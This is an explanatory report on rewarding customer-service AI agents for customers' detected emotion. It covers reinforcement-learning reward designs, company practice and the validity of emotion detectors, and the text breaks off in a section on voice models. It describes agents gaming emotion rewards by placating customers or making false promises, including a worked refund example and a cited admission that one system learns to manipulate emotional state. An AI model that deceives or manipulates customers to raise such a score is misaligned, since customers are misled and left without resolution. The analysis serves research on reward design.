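# Training customer service agents on detected customer emotion

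## What does it mean to reward a service agent for the customer's emotion?

A service agent is an AI system that talks with a company's customers and can act for them, for example by issuing a refund or changing a booking. Developers often improve these agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out responses and learns to repeat those that earn a high score. Developers can base the score on the customer's mood, which software can estimate from the customer's voice, face or typed words.

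Suppose a customer phones about a refund that never arrived, and software scores the opening of the call as angry. The agent apologises, acknowledges how frustrating the wait must be, and promises the money within five working days. The customer's voice slows down, and the software now scores it as calm. Training rewards this change, so the agent becomes more likely to respond the same way to the next angry caller. But the score doesn't measure whether anyone sent the money. If the agent had found the stuck payment and released it, the customer's voice might have calmed just as much, and training would have reinforced that behaviour instead. The same signal can therefore teach an agent to fix customers' problems or to calm customers without fixing them, and researchers disagree about which it mostly teaches.

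### Policy, reward and proxy

At each turn of a conversation the agent has a record of everything so far and chooses what to do next: a reply, and sometimes an operation such as issuing a voucher. Its learned rule for choosing is the policy. In current agents the policy is a language model, and changing the policy means adjusting the model's internal weights. One whole conversation, from greeting to goodbye, is an episode. The reward is the number that training tries to make as large as possible. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, a team at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, use the standard statement of the goal:

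J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive turns, and γ is a discount factor, usually between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over the conversations the policy would produce. Training searches for the policy with the largest J. Anything else the company cares about has to be included in the rewards or in an explicit constraint, such as the Meituan team's ceiling on vouchers.

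Several of the company teams discussed below use a method called group relative policy optimization. The agent continues the conversation from the same opening several times (four, in the Meituan experiments), and the algorithm compares each version's reward with the group's average. It then adjusts the agent's weights to make the replies in the higher-scoring versions more likely. This doesn't require an explanation of why one version scored higher than another.

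An emotion reward is computed from the customer's detected or simulated emotion. Like almost every reward, it is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers use in place of the one that matters. What matters most in customer service is resolution, meaning that the customer's problem is solved, whatever the customer feels when the conversation ends. An emotion reward is two steps removed from resolution, because the score is a proxy for the customer's feeling, which is itself a proxy for a solved problem. Resolution is hard to observe by other means too. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) judge their live support agent at the firm T-Tech partly by the share of conversations that close without a human operator. They warn that closure does not necessarily mean resolution, so they separately track how many customers come back within 48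 hours.

### Simulated customers

Reinforcement learning requires thousands of conversations, and the agent may perform badly in the early ones. Few companies would want it to practice on real customers, so developers train it with a user simulator, a program that plays the customer.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Infusing Emotions into Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, built a customer simulator for an agent that finds and books things such as restaurants. The simulator receives a goal, a persona, the turn number and the agent's latest sentence, then generates the customer's emotion, followed by the customer's next line. Training took 15,000 simulated conversations, about 40 hours on a single graphics card. The Meituan simulator is a much larger language model. Its instructions specify how the customer communicates, how readily they volunteer facts, how cooperative they are in a dispute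 and how emotionally stable they are. When the conversation ends, the simulator returns a rating of the service.

Vendors sell simulated callers too. The start-up Sierra offers callers with varying emotional states, accents and background noise. The Letter Two's *Sierra Debuts Voice Sims to Train AI Agents for Chaotic Customer Calls* (2025) quotes a company spokesperson who lists "coming up with training data" among their uses. In Sierra's product, though, a language model judges whether the agent met the test's criteria, which is different from rewarding the agent when the caller is cheerful.

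"The customer's emotion" means something different when the customer is simulated. Software has to infer a real caller's feeling from outward signs and may get it wrong, but a simulated caller has no feeling to infer. The program generates the label "dissatisfied" and then a sentence to match. An agent trained with such a program learns what the program responds to, and only a trial with people can show whether they respond the same way.

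### Emotion, sentiment and satisfaction

Writers in this field often confuse different kinds of measurement. Emotion recognition software assigns a person an emotion category or score. The recogniser in the booking experiments, for example, classifies text using labels such as satisfied, dissatisfied and abusive. A sentiment score is coarser, a single number for how positive or negative an utterance or conversation appears. Feng and colleagues convert their emotion labels to +1, 0 or −1, which keeps only the valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is).

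A satisfaction rating comes from the customer rather than from a detector. Webex's *What is CSAT?*, a guide for call centres, describes the usual form as a short survey after the interaction, typically with one question on a scale from 1 to 5. Customers are asked to rate the service, but their emotion may be about something else. A traveller who is still furious about a lost suitcase can give full marks to the agent who traced it, and a customer who stayed polite throughout may give the lowest mark.

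The Meituan simulator bases its "satisfaction" on both whether the agent resolved the problem and the customer's final emotional state. Such a reward is partly for emotion and partly for resolution, which isn't clear from the name.

### Four uses of detected emotion

Companies can do several things with an emotion score, and most of them involve no reward at all.

The most familiar use of detected emotion is monitoring, in which software scores conversations afterward so that managers can see where customers become upset. Intercom, the company behind the service agent Fin, sells one such score, the "CX Score". Plushcap's *More context, more confidence*, a summary of an Intercom post, lists emotion among the score's criteria, along with answer quality and customer effort. A second use is routing angry or urgent cases to staff sooner. A company can also give the detected emotion to the agent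 so that it adapts its reply to the customer's tone. Salesforce describes both routing and adaptation in its guide to customer service agents.

The remaining use, and the subject here, is to reward the agent for the customer's emotion. Unlike the other uses, this one can train the detector's mistakes into the agent's behavior. If a monitoring tool mistakes sarcasm for delight, a chart is slightly wrong. If a routing tool does so, one caller waits longer than necessary. But when the score is the reward, training pushes the agent toward replies that raise it, and a reply that exploits a mistake can earn the same reward as one that helps the customer.

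The boundary is less clear in practice, because an agent can receive the emotion as both information and reward, as the booking agent does. A company that tests several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the happiest callers is also optimising for emotion, but by hand, more slowly and with milder pressure.

### Why developers want an emotion score

Companies could instead ask customers what they thought, but most customers do not answer. Published response rates are scarce. On Intercom's user forum, a user named Dhawal reports that the rate at one firm fell from 35% in the first quarter to 25% in August, so even in the first quarter about two customers in three left no rating. The average rating meanwhile stayed between 93% and 95%, which hints that the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Fin's *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed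 CSAT* reports that conversations with a survey response score 13% higher on Intercom's automated measure than conversations without one. Intercom sells that measure as a replacement for surveys, so it has an interest in the finding, but a bias towards contented respondents seems plausible.

Survey ratings also arrive only after the conversation has ended, and each rating applies to the whole conversation. In training, a clumsy opening and the sentence that rescued the call therefore receive the same credit. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for handling upset users, criticizes standard training methods for this and adds a reward after each reply, based on how upset the simulated user is. Feng and colleagues likewise use emotion because it gives the agent feedback during the conversation, whereas task success (whether the stated goal was met) gives it only at the end. Liu (2025), in *Optimizing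 Conversational Product Recommendation via Reinforcement Learning*, a proposal without experiments, draws the same contrast for sales agents between positive sentiment, which is available immediately, and a purchase or survey score, which comes later.

Low cost is another attraction. People have to label examples to build a detector, but it can then score every turn of every conversation at almost no expense. This is useful to a company with millions of conversations and a survey that reaches only a minority of them.

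### What companies say they do

Despite the approach's appeal, we found no company document from 2025 or 2026 that describes a deployed service agent trained on the detected emotion of real customers. Companies that do describe their training mostly describe other methods.

Intercom is the most informative vendor. In 2026 it moved nearly all of Fin's English chat and email conversations to its own model, Apex, and Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* reports that the agent resolves almost two million issues a week. VentureBeat reports that Intercom based the reinforcement learning on real resolution outcomes, and that the model had to learn to tell a resolved issue from a customer who is still frustrated. Frustration may therefore enter the training as evidence of whether an issue was resolved, but neither account explains how. Intercom also charges $0.99 per resolved interaction, which gives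 it a commercial reason to care about whatever it counts as a resolution. The closest its material comes to an emotion reward is an undated glossary entry, Fin's *Reinforcement Learning*, which lists "CSAT and sentiment scores" among the feedback that customer service offers for reinforcement learning. The entry adds that Fin uses reinforcement learning, but does not state that sentiment is part of Fin's own reward. For the later Apex 2.0, Fin advertises 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations, but no emotional measure.

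Research papers from companies with live agents give more detail and support the same conclusion. At T-Tech, the reward depends mainly on whether the records the agent retrieved support its factual claims, and whether those claims cover what a human operator had correctly told the customer. The firm's quality assessors did list ignoring a customer's frustration among the agent's errors, but they were judging the reply rather than measuring the customer's mood. In a randomised test against the older bot, the share of conversations closed without an operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, and repeat contacts fell.

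Gao (a different Gao, at ByteDance), Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, reward their agent largely through a language model that grades its replies. The criteria for dialogue quality include empathy, understanding the request and taking initiative. Further rewards cover compliance with company rules, correct use of tools, business risk and hallucination. Again, the grade is for what the agent wrote. At Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery service, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, train a live agent on verified corrections of its own failures. They use customer satisfaction to compare the new agent with the one it replaces, which is the mild kind of selection described above.

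Among companies with large service operations, Meituan has come closest to rewarding a service agent for the customer's emotion. Its reward depends partly on the customer's final emotional state, but the customer is simulated by a language model, and the reported results come from simulated food delivery disputes and a public benchmark.

Hume AI, which sells voice models and emotion measurement, once used language closer to rewarding an agent for the customer's emotion. In 2024 its founder, Alan Cowen, told the press that the company was building AI that "learns directly from proxies of human happiness", as Biometric Update reported, though the product was a general voice interface rather than specifically a service agent. The company's more recent *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt* is more careful. It calls for a reward based on human judgements of how the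 agent sounds, kept separate from the reward for completing the task, so that a model cannot "buy warmth score by abandoning the task."

This evidence covers only what companies publish. Training signals are commercially sensitive (Intercom would not name the model that Apex builds on), and a firm could use an emotion reward without announcing it. The evidence also doesn't cover large suppliers such as Genesys, NICE, Amazon Connect and Decagon. The documented cases so far come from research, and nearly all of the training uses simulated users. Besides the booking agent and *EIBench*, these cases include *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025), which rewards a reply for the emotion it produces in a simulated customer relative to alternative replies, and *RLVER* (2025), which trains an empathetic chat model on a simulated user's final emotion score.

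Whether companies should follow depends on three questions. The first is whether the score is valid, since a quieter voice on the refund call could mean that the customer is relieved or has given up. The second is whether the reward favours placating customers, which means improving their mood without bringing resolution closer. Feng and colleagues are optimistic about their method, but they concede in their ethics statement that the system "learns how to manipulate human emotional state", and they call for greater deliberation before anyone deploys it in more complex settings. The third is what developers could reward instead. Verified facts, confirmed resolutions and repeat contacts are all candidates, but each is also a proxy.

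## How is an emotion score turned into a reward?

To build an emotion reward, developers have to convert what the customer said and how they said it into a number, and decide which of the agent's replies to assign it to. These decisions can change what the agent learns even when the detector stays the same. In the worked example below, two formulas use identical emotion scores but rank an honest refund call and a dishonest one in opposite orders.

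### From a caller's voice to a number

An early experiment on a telephone line for bus information went through every step. In *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, Shi and Yu (2018) used recordings of 914 calls to an automated system. They labelled the caller's mood by hand in 50 of the calls, or 517 turns, and judged 254 turns neutral, 253 negative and only 10 positive. On a sample of 37 recordings, two annotators reached an agreement of 0.74, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

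A detector starts from features, which are measurements of a single turn. For the bus calls, software computed 1,584 properties of the sound, such as pitch and volume, and a selection procedure kept 20 of them. Shi and Yu added 164 features for the words and eight for events in the conversation. Those eight covered whether the caller interrupted, pressed a button instead of speaking, or started over, and whether either side repeated itself. Each of these four events had one feature for the current turn and one for the total so far.

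A classifier then turns the features into a probability for each label, for example 70% negative, 28% neutral and 2% positive. Shi and Yu's classifier reached an F1 score of 0.686. F1 combines the share of the detector's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The classifier scored 0.664 with the words alone, 0.635 with the sound alone and 0.596 with the eight behavioural features alone.

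Later detectors follow the same sequence with larger models. *Bimodal Speech Emotion Recognition Using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Heusser, Freymuth and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that transcribes speech and processes the transcript with a language model, while a second network processes the sound. A final layer combines their outputs into probabilities for happiness, sadness, anger and neutrality.

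The developer then assigns a value to each emotion and weights it by its probability. Shi and Yu used this formula:

r = −5·P(negative) − P(neutral) + 10·P(positive)

The turn in the example above would earn −3.5 − 0.28 + 0.2 = −3.58. Shi and Yu chose the weights for simplicity, and nothing in the recordings shows that delight should count twice as much as anger. Feng and colleagues convert only the predicted label, not the probabilities, so their agent receives the same score for a barely satisfied customer as for an obviously satisfied one.

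Developers must also choose whether to score the agent's own words or the customer's reaction to them. *HappyBot* (Shin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tried both with a model for small talk. When a person described freezing in fear as their turn came on a roller coaster, the model trained to produce positive-sounding replies answered, "That sounds like a lot of fun!", while the model trained on the other person's predicted reaction answered, "Oh wow! I bet you were scared." Human raters gave the reaction-trained model 3.33 out of 5 for empathy, against 3.18 for the other. The predictor that supplied its reward was about 71% accurate. The reward designs compared below all score the customer's reaction.

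### From the number to a changed policy

A reply can affect the customer's mood several turns later. Training therefore credits each reply with its own reward and with the rewards that follow, a sum called the return:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

This is the discounted sum from the overall training goal, but it starts at reply t instead of at the opening. Shi and Yu set the discount factor γ to 0.9, so an angry reaction three replies later counts for about 73% of its value.

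The algorithm then adjusts the agent's weights. In its simplest form, the adjustment is:

new weights = old weights + η · Σₜ (Rₜ − b) · ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here hₜ is the conversation so far, aₜ is the agent's reply, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability of that reply under the policy. ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make the reply more likely, and η is a small step size. The baseline b is the return normally expected during training. The update makes a reply more likely if its return exceeds b and less likely if it falls short. The equation doesn't refer to emotion, so it would work the same way if the rewards came from sales or random numbers.

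Shin and colleagues fit a small model to predict the baseline, while group relative policy optimization uses the average of several conversations with the same opening. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), who train models for emotional support in *MICA*, found that returns differ systematically between early and late turns, so they compare a reply's return only with the returns at the same turn in the other conversations.

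### What the bus experiment rewarded

For reinforcement learning, Shi and Yu replaced the real callers with a simulated one, which had a departure place, a destination and a travel time but no voice. To assign it a sentiment, they counted how often the agent had asked for each item and looked for a real call with the same counts. They scored the simulated turn using the interruptions, button presses, repetitions and restarts from the matching real turn. They left out the sound and the words because neither would have been valid for a simulated caller.

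Real calls matched only 36% of the simulated turns. For the others, the most successful version of the reward subtracted 2.5 points if the agent repeated a question and 1 point otherwise. It subtracted another point for any interruption. Shi and Yu's sentiment reward was therefore partly a penalty for repeating questions. In one of their sample conversations, the agent asks again for a destination that the caller has just given and loses 4.01 points. It then repeats its request for the departure place, which no real call matched, and loses the fixed 2.5 points.

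The same conversation ends with the agent reporting that there is "no result that matches your request", which earns it 20 points. Reporting the outcome of the search counts as success, whatever it is. The formula applies no sentiment score to that last turn, so the agent loses no points for giving bad news.

Shi and Yu compared this reward with an ordinary one that gave 20 points for success, subtracted 10 for failure and subtracted 1 for each of the other turns. Task success settled at 92.4% with the ordinary reward and 94.3% with the best sentiment reward. The gap was wider halfway through training, at 55% against 60%. The sentiment rewards also shortened the conversations.

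These gains are statistically significant, but sentiment probably did not produce them. A version of the reward that used a randomly chosen caller's behaviour whenever it found no match still reached 93.8%, which is most of the improvement. A likely reason is that positive turns were so rare. Without them, the formula always gives between −1 and −5, so nearly any version penalises each turn more than the ordinary reward does and pushes the agent to finish sooner. Shi and Yu instead credit the agent's adaptation to the caller's mood. The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that frequent feedback about friction in a conversation can help an agent complete a task. Both training and testing used the simulated caller, so the experiment provides no evidence about how real callers felt.

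### Four reward designs

Let m₀ be the mood score of the customer's opening message, mₜ the score after the agent's t-th reply, and mₙ the score after the last reply. Researchers have built rewards from these scores in four main ways.

| Design | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Level at each turn | rₜ = mₜ | Feng and colleagues |
| Change from the previous turn | rₜ = mₜ − mₜ₋₁ | Zhang and colleagues |
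| Comparison of candidate replies | rₜ = (mₜ − average over candidates) ÷ standard deviation | *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* |
| Score at the end | rₙ = mₙ, and 0 before that | *RLVER* |

The simplest design rewards the level of emotion, but pleasant turns add up, so an agent can earn more by prolonging a cheerful conversation. Feng and colleagues prevent this by shifting the scale to βc − β, where c scores the customer's emotion as +1, 0 or −1 and β is 2. A satisfied customer yields 0, a neutral one −2 and a dissatisfied or abusive one −4. Each turn also subtracts one point, and the conversation ends with +80 for success or −40 for failure. The emotion reward from an extra turn can therefore never offset that turn's one-point penalty. Shi and Yu made no such shift, and two turns that their detector scored as certainly positive would have earned as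 much as a completed task. Their data contained so few positive turns that the problem probably never arose.

The level also depends heavily on what happened earlier. A careless reply to a customer who is already content can earn more than an excellent reply to a furious one. In 2019, Heusser and colleagues pointed out that an emotion is brief but can leave a lasting mood, so one good turn may make a caller sound happier for the rest of the call. The detector would then label later neutral turns as happy, and the agent would collect reward for them. They proposed rewarding the change in each emotion's probability since the previous turn, ΔP(e) = P(e | hₜ) − P(e | hₜ₋₁), multiplied by the value assigned to that emotion. They built the detector but did not train an agent with this reward.

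Zhang and colleagues later compared level and change in emotional support rather than customer service. In their simulation, a language model tracks how far a user is from having their emotional needs met. One reward used that distance after each reply, and the other used how much the reply reduced it. Rewarding the reduction gave better results on all three benchmarks. When the algorithm pooled early and late turns for comparison, training on the distance barely improved the model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the pooling, because a reply's position in the conversation distorted its score.

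Changes have a useful mathematical property, which is that the intermediate scores cancel when they are added together:

(m₁ − m₀) + (m₂ − m₁) + … + (mₙ − mₙ₋₁) = mₙ − m₀

Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the customer's mood at the start and end of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from potential-based shaping, a method of adding intermediate feedback to a reward. Keeping a happy customer talking adds nothing to the total by itself, but a longer conversation can still increase it if the mood keeps improving. When Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to long-term returns, the average test conversation grew from about 27 turns to 32. They consider this desirable in emotional support, but a customer waiting for a refund would probably prefer a shorter conversation.

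Another way to remove the effect of history is to compare candidate replies to the same customer in the same mood, so that an easy customer gives no advantage. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, training discards the comparison if the simulated customer reacts equally well or badly to all the candidates. The method needs a simulator because a real customer can't hear four answers to one question and react to each independently. It also measures only the immediate reaction, so the paper's system adds a separate reward for completing the task.

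The score at the end of the conversation ignores everything in between. In *RLVER*, that score runs from 0 to 100, and dividing it by 100 gives the reward for the whole dialogue. An agent can upset the user early and lose nothing if it repairs the damage. But every reply then shares the same credit, which can slow learning considerably. *EIBench* therefore combines its turn-by-turn feedback with the final score:

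credit for reply t = standing of the final score in its group + α · (change at t − average change in the conversation)

Subtracting the average means that the second part only moves credit between replies within a conversation, without making one conversation as a whole look better than another. A small model trained with the full formula averaged +22.4 on the benchmark, where 0 means that the simulated user ended in the same state as at the start. The model averaged −4.9 when trained without the feedback at each turn, and +10.0 with that feedback but without subtracting the average.

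### One refund call, scored four ways

An example with invented numbers shows how the designs can give conflicting results. A customer complains that a refund never arrived. The mood score runs from −1 (furious) to +1 (delighted), and the opening message scores −0.6. In both versions of the call, the agent apologizes in the first reply, then looks up the payment and finds that the bank rejected it because the customer had closed the card.

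In the honest version, the second reply explains this and warns that a new payment will take three weeks. The customer gets angrier. The agent then takes new bank details, sends the payment, and gives the customer a reference number and a date. In the dishonest version, the second reply promises that the money will arrive within five days. The customer cheers up, then becomes slightly uneasy when the agent can't provide a reference number.

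| Mood score after | Opening | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest bad news | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| False assurance | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.3 |

The four designs turn these scores into the following rewards.

| Design | Honest bad news | False assurance | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, added over four replies | −0.9 | +0.7 | False assurance |
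| Change, added over four replies | +1.0 | +0.9 | Honest bad news |
| Comparison of the two second replies | −1 | +1 | False assurance |
| Score at the end | +0.4 | +0.3 | Honest bad news |

The level design penalises the honest agent for as long as the customer is angry, and the later recovery is too short to make up for it. The comparison design uses only the reaction to the second reply. The two candidates' scores average −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so they normalise to −1 and +1. With only two candidates, this would happen however small the difference between their scores.

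The change design favours honesty here only if the second reply receives enough credit for the recovery that follows. Without discounting, the return from that reply onwards is 0.8 for the honest agent and 0.7 for the dishonest one. With γ at 0.9, as in the bus experiment, the returns are 0.64 and 0.72, so the false assurance earns more. If the second reply received credit only for its immediate effect, the honest reply would earn −0.4 and the dishonest one +0.8. A developer who adjusts the discount factor to make training more stable could therefore change whether the agent learns to lie.

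The result also depends on the customer's last reaction. If the honest agent's customer is still annoyed about the three weeks and ends the call at +0.2 instead of +0.4, all four designs give more reward to the false assurance. None of the designs includes the customer's mood on the sixth day, when the money has not arrived.

If task success could be measured reliably, the reward for it would outweigh any emotion reward the agent earns from the false promise. In Feng and colleagues' reward, success and failure are 120 points apart, while emotion can change the total by at most 16 points over four turns. Their simulator can check whether the task succeeded, but a company often can't at the end of a call. If the company counts the false promise as a success, the agent earns the 80 points for success as well as the emotion reward.

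### Unavoidable bad news

Heusser and colleagues recognised part of this problem in their proposal. They warned that an agent with bad news to deliver should not lose reward for a negative reaction that anyone would have expected. Their solution is to subtract the expected change in emotion from the actual one:

rₜ = Σₑ f(e) · [ΔP(e) − ΔP′(e)]

Here f(e) is the value assigned to emotion e, such as −1 for anger, ΔP(e) is the observed change in its probability, and ΔP′(e) is the change the message would normally cause. One suggestion is to have a second neural network estimate the expected reward directly, so that training would need only one subtraction.

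In the refund call, suppose the estimator predicts that news of a failed payment will lower the customer's mood by 0.6. If the mood falls by only 0.4, the honest agent earns +0.2 for breaking the news well. If the estimator predicts that a promise of payment will raise the mood by 0.8, and it does, an agent that makes the promise falsely earns nothing. The honest agent therefore scores higher with the correction, though it would score lower on the raw change in mood.

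This works only if the estimator takes the agent's reply into account. If it predicts the reaction only from the conversation before the reply, its estimate is the same for both versions, and subtracting it leaves the false assurance with its advantage of 1.2. The estimate then acts like the baseline in the policy update, which makes training steadier but doesn't change which reply training favours.

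An estimator that does consider the reply has a different problem, because it also removes the reward for good news. An agent that finds and releases a stuck payment earns nothing, because the customer was expected to be pleased. An agent that wrongly refuses a refund isn't penalized for the customer's anger, since refusals normally make people angry. So the corrected reward measures how well the agent delivers a message. Developers would need another signal for whether the message was true and whether the agent could have done more. Heusser and colleagues left training an agent to future work, so their proposal contains no evidence on how well the correction performs.

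*EIBench* takes a different approach and adjusts the target to the situation. Each scenario specifies where the simulated user's mood starts and what a realistic good outcome would be. For movement in the right direction, the score is:

score = (final mood − starting mood) ÷ (target mood − starting mood), up to a maximum of 1

In scenarios where the agent must refuse a request, the target is a user who is less frustrated and still willing to talk, even if they are not satisfied with the refusal. If anger starts at 80 out of 100 and the target is 30, an agent that brings it down to 40 scores 0.8. The benchmark scores the user's relationship with the agent the same way and averages the two scores.

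With such a target, an honest refusal can earn the full reward, and the cap removes any extra reward for pleasing the user beyond the target. But someone has to set the target in advance. In *EIBench*, a language model proposes it and a second check corrects it. This is harder to do for a live call, where the facts emerge during the conversation. The formula also includes only the user's mood and relationship with the agent, so a user who calms down because the agent gave in or made a promise it couldn't keep can reach the same target.

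## Do emotion detectors measure what customers feel?

All the reward formulas above use the mood score without correcting its mistakes. A detector's accuracy, which developers often quote as evidence that it works, usually measures how often the software agrees with people who watched or listened to someone or read what they wrote. Those people may have been wrong about what that person felt.

### What a valid score requires

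A measure is valid if it measures what its name suggests. A customer emotion score should agree with what customers report feeling. It should also mean the same thing for different people in different situations, and work on ordinary conversation as well as on actors' performances.

Self-reports are an imperfect standard. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) points out that some people can't put their feelings into words, and that a person may have an emotion without being aware of it. But the review found no objective measure, in the body or the brain, that reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. In anger, for example, the electrical conductance of the skin can rise, fall or stay the same. Asking customers what they feel remains the best check available.

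Developers often train detectors on the judgements of outside labellers instead. Heusser and colleagues used part of a 12-hour collection of dialogues performed by ten professional actors. At least three annotators labelled each dialogue, and agreement among them was 74.6%. The detector matched their labels 73.5% of the time, which was a good result in 2019. But the labels record how the actors sounded to listeners, and an actor playing a furious customer may have felt calm. Shi and Yu's hand-labelled bus calls had a similar limitation.

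A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose a detector's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the labellers' scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the labellers' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with what customers report. Write D for the detector, L for the labellers and F for the reported feelings. The correlation between the detector and the feelings must then lie between these limits:

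r(D,F) = r(D,L) · r(L,F) ± √[(1 − r(D,L)²)(1 − r(L,F)²)]

With these numbers, the correlation between the detector's output and customers' feelings must lie between 0.07 and 0.83. If the detector's differences from the labellers are unrelated to customers' feelings, it is the product of the two known correlations, 0.45. So a detector can match its labellers closely and still measure customers' feelings poorly.

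### Faces

Phone and chat agents can't see customers' faces, but research on faces is a useful starting point because it has often compared outward signs of emotion with people's own reports. Barrett and colleagues reviewed this research to test what they call the common view, in which a smile shows happiness, a scowl anger and a frown sadness. They ask how often people make the predicted face when they feel the emotion (reliability) and how rarely people make it when they don't (specificity).

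The largest meta-analysis in Barrett and colleagues' review covers 76 studies and 4,487 participants. On average, people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% for individual emotions. Barrett and colleagues consider reliability between 20% and 40% weak. The intensity of the expression correlated with the measure of emotion at 0.31 on average. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett estimates that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. At other times they may cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

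Suppose that 100 of 1,000 customers on video calls are angry, that a quarter of the angry ones scowl, and that 5% of the other 900 also scowl, perhaps because they are searching for an order number. Software that recognised scowls perfectly would flag 25 angry customers and 45 who aren't angry, and miss the other 75 angry ones. Only 36% of the customers it flagged would be angry. The 5% is invented, and Barrett and colleagues found that most studies do not report the real figure.

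A person's expression also depends on who is watching. Barrett and colleagues describe a study of 55 winning judo fighters, of whom only eight produced the smile with wrinkled eyes that people associate with genuine happiness. All eight did so while interacting with someone. In other experiments, an adult whom preschool children did not know gave them a disappointing present, such as broken sunglasses. The children smiled and thanked the adult, though many slumped their shoulders and criticized the present. A customer who smiles at a courteous agent may also be disappointed.

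*Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial face-reading software with both kinds of standard. The researchers filmed 148 Korean adults who sat alone and watched clips chosen to be joyful, frightening, sad or neutral. The software's agreement with an experienced rater, who judged still images from the recordings, was 0.94 for joy and around 0.7 for the other expressions, where 1 is perfect agreement.

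Agreement with the participants' own ratings varied much more between emotions. The association between facial expression and reported feeling was robust in both sexes for joy, but weak or absent for sadness. Participants' median rating of their sadness during the sad clips was 7.3 on a scale from 0 to 9. But the software's median score for negative expressions was 0.18 during those clips and 0.17 during the neutral ones, on a logarithmic scale. An agent rewarded with this software would have received nearly the same score for making people sad as for leaving them indifferent. A disappointed customer who sits quietly might also score about the same as an indifferent one.

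### Researchers who find more regularity

Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner, Disa Sauter and Jessica Tracy find this picture too pessimistic in their companion article to the review by Barrett and colleagues. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, they accept that expressions don't match the six basic emotions one to one, but say that most scientists consider expressions meaningful. They propose measuring the voice, head and body along with the face. Both sides therefore accept that facial expressions vary, but disagree about how much information they carry.

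Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same results. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 between an emotion and its full predicted expression, or 0.23 when partial expressions counted too. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and the intensity of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), treats the same results as a substantial association and calculates that the effect is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology.

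Both readings are reasonable for different purposes. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that expressions and emotions are related, but it also means that one accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other, which is far too little to judge an individual customer. Psychologists usually need evidence of a relationship, but an emotion reward depends on judging individual customers accurately, at least when it scores one conversation at a time.

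*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) best illustrates the difference. Participants in North America, Europe, Japan and elsewhere filmed themselves watching short videos of births, funerals, accidents and practical jokes, and reported what they felt. The study collected 45,231 reactions to 2,185 videos. A statistical model used one person's facial expressions to predict the feelings that viewers typically reported for the same video. Its predictions correlated with those reports at 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. When the researchers averaged the expressions of everyone who had watched the same video, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80, after a correction for sampling error.

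These figures do not establish how well a person's face reflects their feelings, because the model predicted the average viewer's feelings and the researchers compared its predictions with other people's reports. The instructions also told participants to "use your face expressively", which few customers do on purpose. Cowen founded Hume AI and so has a commercial interest in the subject, although the low figures for individual faces do little to help the company's case. If the results hold, the study supports using software to compare average reactions to two versions of a service much more than it supports scoring a single customer.

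*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Bownds, 2020) describes earlier research in which Cowen and others used machine learning to link facial expressions to social situations. This is also evidence that expressions follow regular patterns, but a situation is a weaker guide to what someone feels than a self-report, since people at a party may smile whatever their mood.

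Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, looked for differences between the facial expressions of 22 positive emotions. On video, 163 Dutch speakers recounted times they had felt each emotion, then chose the few seconds in which they thought they had expressed it most intensely. Nine emotions had a distinct pattern of facial movement, eight shared a pattern with one other emotion, and five, including admiration, had none. The expressions of nine of the 22 emotions did not significantly involve smiling, so software that mainly counts smiles would miss some kinds of pleasure. Since the participants picked their most expressive moments, the patterns are probably harder to find in an ordinary conversation.

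Even trained actors vary in how they express the same emotion. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 categories of emotion. Only the expressions for fear, happiness and surprise were moderately reliable and specific, while those for anger, the emotion that matters most to a complaints department, were not.

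### Voices

Many phone agents convert the caller's speech to text before a language model processes it, which discards the tone of voice. Newer voice models process the sound directly. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) tested whether eight of these models, including two of Google's Gemini models, can detect frustration in how someone speaks.

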